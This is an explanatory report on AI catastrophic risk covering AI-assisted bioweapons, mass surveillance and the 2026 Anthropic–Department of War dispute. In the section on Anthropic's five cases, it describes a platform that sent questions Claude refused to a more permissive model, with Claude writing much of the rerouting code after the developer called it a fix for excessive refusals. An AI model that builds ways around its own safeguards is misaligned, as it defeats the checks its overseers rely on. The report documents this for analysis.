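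Jetelina and Dillavou make the same argument with Ebola, which can kill up to 90% of patients but spreads only through close contact, and measles, which is extremely contagious but much less deadly. They describe this trade-off between deadliness and contagiousness as very hard to get around, though not impossible.

Smallpox suggests that the limit is not very strict. It killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, in a population with no immunity. Evolution also changes viruses in small steps, and the virus has to survive each one. An engineer can make many changes at once, but doesn't necessarily know which ones to make.

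Wilke's argument also works much better against extinction than against catastrophe. He regards COVID as close to the worst that a pandemic virus can do, because it was severe enough to kill many millions and mild enough for people to ignore, and he doubts that a designed virus could do more damage. But a virus that did a tenth as much would still pass the threshold of 100,000 deaths several times over. To rule out a catastrophe of that size, Wilke needs a separate claim, that designing such a virus is virtually impossible and will stay so for a few decades.

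That claim has been harder to defend since August 2026, when researchers published their work on AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. Scientific American notes that these viruses are more than 90% similar to known ones and dangerous to only one species of bacteria, and that the model was not trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. The result doesn't show that AI can give chosen properties to a virus that infects humans, which would require data the model never had.

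*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) takes a position between Wilke and the pessimists. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, agrees that AI can't invent a new virus from nothing, but says it already lets moderately skilled people change the properties of existing ones. His evidence is the improvement in a related task, designing proteins that attach to a target. In 2022 a team had to test about a thousand designs to find one that worked, and by 2025 it had to test about two. That brings the work within reach of small groups, though they still need a laboratory and suppliers.

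An experiment on viruses that infect only bacteria could test the trade-off. If AI tools repeatedly produced viruses that both spread better and killed more effectively than natural ones, Wilke's main argument would be much weaker. If the tools kept failing despite better models and more data, pessimists should accept that there is a biological limit that more computing power doesn't remove.

### Does AI help defenders as much?

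Kaelber expects AI tools to deliver cures before they cause harm, because drug developers are already using them. Jetelina and Dillavou also think AI could help scientists understand a new virus and produce a vaccine sooner. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who co-chaired a US National Academies committee on the subject, says much the same in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025). But he wants governments to weigh that benefit against the risk of misuse.

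Pessimists can reply that attackers have the advantage. An attacker needs one agent that works once, while defenders have to notice the outbreak, develop a countermeasure, test it, make it in huge quantities and persuade people to take it. AI helps defenders most with developing the countermeasure, which is only one of these steps.

Both arguments have some force. If infections double every five days, a 30-day delay leads to 64 times as many cases, so any time AI saves is extremely valuable. But if designing a vaccine takes 30 days and testing and manufacturing it take another 300, using AI to cut the design to one day would reduce the total from 330 days to 301, a saving of only 9%.

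Detection has a poor record too. According to the Federation of American Scientists, harmless natural microbes have often set off false alarms in BioWatch, the American programme that monitors the air in cities for biological agents. Better tools would also need people to use them, and Transformer reports that the US government laid off nearly a quarter of its health department's staff in 2025.

The camps agree on defences more than their tone suggests. Wilke wants disease surveillance, vaccination and cleaner indoor air, and Kaelber calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence against AI-enabled attacks. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before dangerous capabilities become undeniable. A person can support all these measures without deciding how likely an attack is, because natural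 epidemics justify most of them.

The next large natural outbreak will be a reasonable test of whether AI helps defence. If health authorities get from the first genome sequence to millions of doses much faster than they did with COVID, the optimists will have real evidence that it does. If the design is ready in days but the doses still take a year, the delay comes from steps that AI hasn't sped up.

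### Two reports from 2025

Two American reports from 2025 seem to conflict. In March, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that no available AI tool could design a new virus. In December, Brent and McKelvey's paper for RAND concluded that AI models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

These findings don't contradict each other, because they are about different tools. The National Academies committee examined whether specialised biological tools let people make new biological agents. It judged that the tools could design toxins, which would threaten people locally without causing an epidemic. It thought they might also predict some features linked to a virus's ability to cause disease, but that there was too little data for them to do much more. Brent and McKelvey instead examined whether general chatbots could help people make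 agents that are already known.

The two reports disagree about how much of a barrier laboratory work is. The committee considered physical production a significant barrier that AI tools don't necessarily lower. Brent and McKelvey think people overrate this barrier, since written instructions can cover much of what an attacker has to do. This repeats the dispute over tacit knowledge, and neither report includes an experiment that could settle it.

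The reports also differ in urgency. The committee proposed an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies watch for particular datasets and abilities and reassess the risk when one appears. One committee member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth is "neither so dire nor so utopian". Brent and McKelvey wanted better tests, but in the June 2025 version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, they acknowledged that the window for introducing them "may have already closed". In the milder summary of the December version, they wrote that broader measures may still be needed. Some of the difference is probably due to format, because two authors can write more freely than a committee whose members must all sign the text.

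One of the triggers suggested in the committee's strategy was an AI model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. The bacterial viruses of August 2026 come close, although they resemble known viruses and not every design worked. They make the committee's finding about virus design at least partly out of date. The next step under the strategy is to assess the risk of weapons development, and anyone who trusted the report in 2025 should now support doing so.

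### What companies' safeguards show about risk

AI companies have put increasingly strict biological safeguards on their models. Their stated reasons stop short of claiming that the models are dangerous, though people often treat the safeguards as proof that they are. Anthropic described the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as precautionary. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that, in tests, that model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance about its newest models, so it restricts many biological questions on them.

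How much outsiders can learn from a company's decision to add safeguards depends on how much evidence the company requires first. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model could seriously help an attacker. A very cautious company would add safeguards to every dangerous model, and perhaps also to 60% of harmless ones because it couldn't rule out the danger. If it announces safeguards, your estimate should rise to about 16%. If the company instead required strong evidence, and added safeguards to every dangerous model but only 5% of harmless ones, your estimate should rise to about 69%. Companies that describe their safeguards as precautionary are saying they are more like the first company.

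The safeguards show that a company's own specialists couldn't rule out a serious danger, and that the company was willing to turn away some legitimate researchers as a result. The company may also have had commercial motives.

Safeguards also make it harder to learn from the absence of attacks. If nobody uses a protected model to cause an epidemic, the protection may have worked, the model may have been useless to attackers, or nobody may have tried. An announced safeguard also may not cover everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, which about 50,000 people could access. Even if none of them asked anything dangerous, the episode is a reason to ask for evidence that a safeguard is working before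 relying on it.

Companies could make their decisions much more informative by stating in advance which test result would lead them to *remove* a safeguard. If no result could lead them to lift a restriction, the restriction is weak evidence about the model.

### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic believes it was the first company to disclose such evidence about its own platform.

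| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Later edited research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the work on weak models, according to Anthropic |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
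| A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them | Helped to develop both | Hardly intervened |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and progress reports | Hardly intervened |

The first case is the most worrying. The application was for gain-of-function research at a military research institute. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. When Claude refused a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting because the developer had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

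Press coverage often went further than the report. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz's article in the New York Times, referred to "potential plots". Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Jetelina and Dillavou introduced the cases as attempts to use AI to do harm. But Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

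The scientists hid their locations, which is the most obvious sign of guilt but weak evidence of it. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in these regions, so a scientist there has to evade its controls even to ask about a cancer drug. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, and the fourth project had an explicit medical purpose.

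Other details are harder to dismiss. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports. In the first, the original plan was to enhance the virus, but later documents described the changes as a loss of function. But scientists may want to hide unpublished work from rivals, and armed forces also do research to protect their own troops. Asking the scientists might not help either. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed their work was basic or defensive.

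The cases are also weak evidence about how much AI adds. In the bird flu case, Anthropic describes the help as mainly clerical. It says its safeguards forced the researcher onto weaker models, but it doesn't describe any failed attempts on stronger ones, so the researcher might have chosen the weaker models because of cost or habit. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a professional a lot of time, but we don't know whether it would have made the experiments more likely to succeed.

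None of the five cases involves a terrorist or a novice. They therefore support the experts who worry about states and trained scientists, but have little bearing on whether a chatbot could enable an angry amateur to commit mass murder. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, so it may have left out cases involving amateurs. The company takes the five cases as evidence that state-linked scientists routinely evade its controls to do research that could be used to cause harm, but it doesn't claim that a biological threat aided by Claude is imminent.

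That conclusion is fair if the company's account is accurate, but outsiders can't check it because the company hasn't named the countries or institutions. Scientists in countries where Claude is available also study dangerous viruses, and nobody can say whether these requests were unusual without knowing how often those scientists make similar ones. Proof of a weapons programme would have to come from inspectors, a defector or an intelligence service, and it would persuade many more people than another set of chat logs.

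## Could AI make mass surveillance a catastrophe?

AI could let a government closely monitor its whole population using far fewer people. Some experts fear that a dictatorship with this power would be almost impossible to overthrow. The best study so far suggests that facial recognition has helped Chinese authorities prevent protests, though the effect was moderate. Nobody has shown that AI has kept in power a regime that would otherwise have fallen. Sceptics think that courts, armies and elections matter more than software, and that the harm surveillance already does deserves more attention than a possible permanent dictatorship.

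### From recordings to a list of names

Governments can collect far more information than their officials can read. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagines a government that records every conversation people have in public. AI could transcribe and interpret all the recordings, then combine them into a picture of most citizens' loyalties.

Suppose a teacher criticises her government on an online forum under a false name. In the past, an official would have had to notice the post, decide that it mattered and spend hours working out who wrote it. An AI system could identify her by comparing the post with what people have written under their real names, then add records of her phone calls and movements. It could summarise her opinions and contacts on one page and score her against everyone else. The official would see only the few hundred people with the highest scores.

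*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested the step of finding the teacher's name, using 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked AI agents to identify each person by searching the web. The agents named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

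Most people who use a false name would be harder to find than those who link to a LinkedIn profile, who aren't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues also point out that the agents used the same clues a skilled investigator would, so AI mainly made the work cheaper. That may be enough to make mass surveillance practical, because a state could always investigate one teacher but couldn't afford to investigate all of them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not create authoritarian practices but greatly reduces the money and labour that governments need for surveillance.

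Human watchers also limited repression because they could refuse orders, warn a friend or leak a file. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, worried a great deal about enemy agents among its staff. According to *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from the Stasi Records Archive, its strict political requirements applied in principle to every employee, from the kitchen help to the minister. A government that uses AI to read its citizens' messages has to trust only the people who run the system, a much smaller group.

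### The Stasi and the price of a reader

The Stasi is the usual comparison because it was unusually large. The same handbook puts its full-time staff at about 91,000 at the end. The Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, counts about 189,000 unofficial informers in 1989, of whom 173,000 worked for the branches that dealt with supposed enemies of the state at home. East Germany had 16 million inhabitants, according to Deutsche Welle's *Citizen Spies* (2008), so there was one full-time employee for every 176 people and one informer in those branches for every 92.

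The table lists these numbers alongside the cost of AI for a population of one million, based on what Lermen and colleagues paid per person.

| For one million inhabitants | Amount |
|---|---|
| Full-time Stasi staff | 5,700 people |
| Stasi informers in the domestic branches | 10,800 people |
| One AI investigation of every inhabitant | $1 million to $4 million |
| The same investigation every day for a year | $365 million to $1.46 billion |

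Using AI agents to investigate everyone daily wouldn't obviously save money, since it would cost between $64,000 and $257,000 a year for each Stasi employee the agents might replace. But this estimate is based on the price of an agent that searches the web to identify a stranger, which is a much bigger job than reading a person's messages from one day.

If each person sends and receives 2,000 words a day and a model reads a million words for $10, reading the two billion words from a million people would cost $20,000 a day. Both numbers are illustrative assumptions. The government could then fully investigate the 1,000 most suspicious people for at most another $4,000 a day. The total would be less than $9 million a year, or about $1,500 for each employee the Stasi had per million people. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be about $15,000 per employee, which is less than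 many countries pay a police officer.

The comparison overstates AI's advantage in some ways. The Stasi's 91,000 employees included guards, cooks and foreign spies, so the number reading or listening was well below 5,700 per million inhabitants. The Stasi also considered its informers more important than its technology. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2016) describes how informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. A model that reads messages can't report what somebody said at dinner unless a phone or other device recorded it.

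In another way, the comparison understates the change. Lichter and colleagues mention two million bugged telephone conversations, one for every eight inhabitants. Even the Stasi had to choose whom to listen to, but a government with AI might be able to listen to everyone.

### The argument for lock-in

Hendrycks and colleagues give a moral reason to worry about lock-in, in addition to the fear that AI could help a regime outlive its dictator. People once accepted things that now seem monstrous, and future generations may see some of what we accept the same way. A permanent regime could prevent them from correcting our mistakes.

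Amodei argues that people should probably worry substantially more about AI in the hands of those who seek or hold power than about terrorists. He is describing AI much stronger than today's, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it could probably break into any computer system, read the world's electronic communications and produce "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government", which might include people who had never voiced their disagreement. The government could then find small groups of opponents and stop them before they grew.

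AI-enabled mass surveillance would make a revolt difficult because people usually join one only if they expect others to join. If the police arrest the first few organisers before they can recruit others, people who agree with them may never learn that they are in the majority.

Amodei considers the objection that people will develop defences, such as better computer security. He replies that a defence against very powerful AI will require very powerful AI. A balance of power between countries wouldn't necessarily help either, because several governments could keep one another in check while each controlled its own citizens, who would have no comparable AI.

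Surveillance is only part of Amodei's scenario, which also includes propaganda and armed drones that need no human soldiers. Without such drones, a regime still depends on police and soldiers to obey orders to arrest the dissidents it identifies, although it can use AI to watch them too. In 1989 about one in 60 East Germans worked for the Stasi as staff or as domestic informers, and the Berlin Wall still fell suddenly. Sceptics can cite this to show that information doesn't save a regime. Amodei could reply that East Germany needed people to act on the information, and that future dictators might not.

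Whether AI could lock in a dictatorship depends on how much it reduces the regime's chance of falling. A hypothetical dictatorship with a 3% chance of falling each year has a 22% chance of surviving for 50 years. If AI reduced the yearly risk by a quarter, the chance of surviving would rise to 32%, which would be bad for its citizens but would not make the regime close to permanent. If AI reduced the risk by nine tenths, the chance would be 86%, and such a regime would last more than 300 years on average. Lock-in would require an effect closer to the second case.

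### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful measurement of AI's effect on repression. The researchers collected 28,023 contracts between Chinese public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition software. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. The researchers combined the contracts with weather records and a database of protests and other unrest drawn from news reports.

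Police buy more facial recognition AI after unrest, so a city with a lot of it may also have a lot of protests, even if the technology works. The researchers therefore used the weather instead of simply comparing places with more and less AI. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether a protest happens in a particular place. If facial recognition suppresses protest, weather that favours protest should have less effect where the police have bought more of the technology.

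They found this by comparing prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, and measured the differences in standard deviations, which show how widely values are spread. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter. For example, weather that would normally lead to eight extra protests would lead to six. An equally large increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras halved the effect, while cameras alone didn't effectively suppress unrest. This is unusually good evidence that the AI made the difference, since nobody watches most of the video from cameras without it.

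The researchers found no such effect from AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run local governments. But the main estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The Chinese government also censors news of unrest, which could skew the results. They were similar, though, for protests, demands and threats, which censors may treat differently.

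The study also supports the claim about human watchers. A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. So AI replaced some patrol officers, but the police still needed staff to interpret its output.

None of this shows that AI keeps the Chinese government in power, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. They measured local unrest, and a regime can survive thousands of local protests or fall because of one. If facial recognition also reduced the yearly risk of collapse by a quarter, which nobody has shown, the imaginary dictatorship would still probably fall within 50 years. However, the data end around 2020, before AI could read and summarise ordinary language well.

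### Which governments buy it?

The same researchers found that repression can help the technology spread. Chinese companies that won a police contract after local unrest were producing about 49% more software products two years later, and their chance of starting to export tripled. MIT News describes a cycle in which the government uses AI to suppress dissent and its purchases promote innovation.

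*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, covers 1,636 international AI deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. This pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in trade in other advanced technologies. Purchases during unrest also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions.

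This doesn't prove that the technology caused the decline. A president who plans to abolish fair elections may buy cameras and replace judges in the same year, but would have replaced the judges even without the cameras. The data also come largely from company announcements and don't show how governments used what they bought. A security system for one bridge counts as a deal, and so does a citywide camera network.

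The study contains some of the best evidence for the sceptics. Mature democracies made an average of 18.2 deals each to buy surveillance AI, compared with 8.5 for other countries. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more only relative to their purchases of other advanced technologies. Yet Beraja and colleagues found no erosion of electoral institutions in mature democracies that imported the Chinese technology. Strong institutions seem to have limited the political damage, at least until 2021. But that is a short time to judge a danger that may build up slowly, and the result concerns elections, not privacy or the treatment of minorities.

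### Xinjiang and the new language models

Experts most often cite the example of Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. A police system there, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, reportedly links people's identity cards to their physical characteristics and constantly looks for behaviour the authorities regard as a sign of instability. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, notes that the authorities have sometimes acted on uncertain predictions.

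Xinjiang shows that a state can collect, link and flag information about a population and use the results against an ethnic group. How much of the repression depends on AI is unclear from this case, because the government also used mass detention and large numbers of police. The study of protests can't settle this either, because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of Xinjiang's public security contracts for AI.

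Evidence about language models mostly concerns what they can do or will agree to do. Hussain tested the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 with 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance, and it gave substantive help with 33. Some of the requests, such as one for a facial recognition system with several cameras, could come from an honest engineer. The test didn't compare ChatGPT's answers with what a web search would provide, so it measured willingness to help rather than how much the help adds. A government that wants to avoid refusals can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

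There is some evidence that people already use AI to help with surveillance. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a surveillance program. The program was meant to monitor social media for demonstrations about human rights and report them to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and translate protest announcements. ChatGPT probably saved a programmer and a translator some time, but they could have done the work without it.

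Hussain describes Russia's Oculus censorship project, which automatically detects forbidden content online and monitors people who share it. American officials have used facial recognition to search driving licence databases for undocumented immigrants. These cases show what governments use AI for, but not how many more people they caught or silenced than they would have with older methods.

### What the sceptics say

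Sceptics point out that surveillance systems make mistakes, and that even a low error rate produces many mistakes when a system watches everybody. SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency, analysed communication records from 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate who had links to terrorism. Suppose 1,000 of them had such links, and such a system found every one while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. It would flag about 55,000 innocent people, who would make up 98% of its list.

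Such a list is almost worthless to a police force that has to convince a court, but a dictatorship might find it quite useful, because it can interrogate all 56,000 people and the rest of the population will learn to be careful. So this objection works better against the claim that mass surveillance catches terrorists than against the claim that it protects dictators. Mistakes still harm a dictator, though, since they waste police time and may turn loyal citizens into opponents.

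Bad information is a bigger problem for the theory of lock-in. Local officials have a reason to hide unrest if their promotion depends on keeping order, and to invent suspects if they must meet a quota. AI that learns from their reports will repeat these distortions. The central government could avoid this by having AI read citizens' messages directly, but citizens who know that the government reads everything will stop writing what they think and may write insincere praise instead. Amodei expects powerful AI to detect hidden disagreement, but nobody has tested whether it could do so across a frightened population.

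People also adapt to surveillance. Lichter and colleagues mention a survey taken after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, in which a substantial share of people said they had changed how they used telecommunications. Some adaptations, such as moving to an encrypted app, protect people, but others, such as no longer discussing politics, give a repressive government the silence it wants.

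Some of the damage from surveillance in East Germany lasted for decades after the regime fell. Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of state borders within East Germany, because the Stasi's state offices recruited informers at different rates while most other policies came from Berlin. Counties with more informers later had less trust, weaker friendships and higher unemployment. Reducing a county's surveillance from the 75th to the 25th percentile would lower long-term unemployment by 0.84 percentage points. The published version (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) also found a lasting loss of trust in other people and in institutions.

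Many critics would rather talk about people whom surveillance is harming now than about a future superintelligence. Hussain mentions a Black man in the United States whom police wrongly arrested because of a false facial recognition match, and research that found the highest error rates for women with darker skin. The Uyghurs already live in an AI-assisted police state.

Concern for present victims and fear of lock-in often lead to the same policies. Limits on how much data a government may collect would help a wrongly suspected migrant today and hinder a future dictator. But the two concerns conflict over accuracy. Someone who mainly wants to prevent wrongful arrests may ask for facial recognition that works equally well on every face, which someone who mainly fears lock-in may see as a better tool for finding every dissident.

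### Serious but not catastrophic?

Researchers could measure how much AI helps with surveillance, much as they have for biology. They could hide messages from a few fictional dissidents in a large set of invented messages, then time how quickly analysts find the dissidents with and without AI. Such tests seem rare. Hussain knows of no safety benchmark devoted to surveillance, although SocialHarmBench includes it among seven subjects.

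Even a good test of this kind would measure only the analysts' work. The government's survival also depends on the economy, the army and what its citizens are willing to risk. Researchers can't randomly assign AI to some dictatorships and not others, then compare them 50 years later. Governments also keep their most powerful systems secret. Studies that use chance differences in weather or geography may be the best evidence available, but they measure smaller effects than the one people fear.

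Experts also have not agreed on the point at which surveillance becomes a catastrophe. Death tolls are a poor measure of its harm, and the Delphi study's term "total surveillance state" does not specify how complete the surveillance must be or how long it must last.

A government might read every message in a country of 50 million people, imprison 2,000 critics a year and lose power after 15 years. By then, it would have imprisoned 30,000 people for their opinions, and millions more would have spent those years afraid to speak. An expert who reserves the word "catastrophe" for mass death or permanent loss of freedom would not use it here. Another might say that 50 million people without free speech for 15 years is a catastrophe by any reasonable standard, though both experts would probably tick "extreme concern" in a survey.

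The slow pace of change also makes experts reluctant to use the word "catastrophe". A government can build a surveillance state through hundreds of contracts, each of which it could still cancel, without the first case or death toll that marks an epidemic. Amodei thinks that in a takeover that relied on surveillance and propaganda, there might never be a clear moment when everyone could see what was happening.

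## Is government surveillance with AI misuse if it is lawful?

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, argued publicly over this question. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans. The department said it would decide for itself, within the law, how to use them. Courts have since ruled on how the government treated Anthropic, but not on whether lawful surveillance can be misuse. Much of the argument is about personal data that the government can buy without a warrant and that AI can analyse in bulk.

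### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

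In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the department was pressing four leading AI companies for the same terms. A senior official told Axios that the two exceptions left a large grey area and that the department couldn't negotiate individual uses with a supplier.

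On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential.

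The last obstacle seems to have been purchased data on Americans. The Decoder, citing the Atlantic and the New York Times, reports that the department agreed to remove phrases such as "as appropriate", which would have let it reinterpret its commitments later. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, still wanted permission to collect and process commercial data on Americans. According to The Spokesman-Review, Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind much of the agency's eavesdropping, but not on commercial bulk data. These details come from people briefed on the talks, so they are less certain than the facts in the court record.

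On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation, which no American company had received before, and told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, which have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had not given it a chance to respond. The department's risk memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, but Lin had undisputed evidence that the company can't access or change a model once the department has deployed it. She also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides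 were "very close" to an agreement.

On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. It took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Lin's finding about remote access doesn't fully answer that concern, because a model can refuse a request without its maker intervening. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control in 2025, although the department used a different version.

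So one designation stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the other designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was also still open in October, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The department had planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

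Even a final victory for Anthropic wouldn't settle who should limit surveillance. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Lin called that a public policy question and declined to answer it. She added that the department was free to find a supplier that would allow all lawful uses.

### What other companies agreed to

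OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on 27 February, within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. The agreement permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI lists mass domestic surveillance among three uses it rules out. The department can reach the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software. OpenAI says it can check independently that nobody uses the models for these purposes, whereas Anthropic had no such check on its own limits.

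The original contract mentioned only "private information", so it did not prevent the use of personal data from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). After criticism, the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the ban covers commercially acquired personal data, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

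As written, this is close to what Anthropic had asked for. The doubts are mostly about the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Tech Policy Press asks how they apply to Americans whose records an agency collects incidentally in a large dataset. Suppose an agency searches the location records of ten million phones for the contacts of one foreign spy. It has processed data about millions of Americans, but it could argue that it didn't deliberately monitor any of them.

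Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the department was also testing models from Google and xAI as replacements for Claude. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and in January he had ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. This suggests that Google and xAI faced the same demand, but it doesn't show whether they negotiated exceptions as OpenAI did.

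### Bought data and the warrant rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant, which means convincing a judge that they have good reason to search a particular person or place. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company.

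In that case, the government had compelled a company to hand over records, but data brokers sell similar information to anyone who pays. The March 2026 article *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* reports that the government can buy location histories, purchase histories and demographic details in bulk. Civil liberties groups have long argued that such purchases violate the Fourth Amendment, while the government has argued that they are legal.

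Amodei's main concern is what AI can do with the data afterwards. An agency could buy location records for a million phones, without names. One phone might spend every night at the same house and every weekday at the same school, which is probably enough to identify the teacher who owns it. The same phone might also have been to a mosque, a cancer clinic and the office of a campaign group. None of these records would reveal much by itself, but together they would describe the teacher's religion, health and politics, and no judge would have approved the search.

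AI makes this work so cheap that the agency could do the same for all million phones. One person quoted in the March article said that surveillance used to be limited by collection and is now limited by the ability to analyse.

Bulk analysis also lets an agency that has bought data search everybody and then choose its suspects, whereas police who need a warrant must have a suspect before they search. A series of lawful steps could therefore produce the result that the warrant rule was meant to prevent.

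This doesn't prove that the practice is illegal, or even that it should be. A shoe company can buy the same records to decide where to advertise, and it may seem odd to let the company know more than a counterterrorism analyst does, although only the government can arrest people.

Congress could settle much of this without mentioning AI, by requiring the government to get a warrant before buying data that it would need a warrant to demand. Amodei notes that members of both parties in Congress have opposed the current practice of buying such data without one. Such a law would make it much less worrying to permit "all lawful uses" of AI.

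### Should a supplier set limits?

Hegseth and Michael argue that the government, not a company, must decide how the armed forces use AI. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department made the same argument in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president and judges can overrule one, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. People who like this refusal might not want a different company to decide which laws it will help the government enforce.

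Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the department and that it may choose another supplier. He claims only that Anthropic may decline to sell its product for certain uses. A company's refusal therefore protects the public only until the customer finds a more willing supplier.

Courts and elections also work badly against secret programmes. People can't easily challenge a search if they never learn that it happened, and voters can't punish a policy they don't know about.

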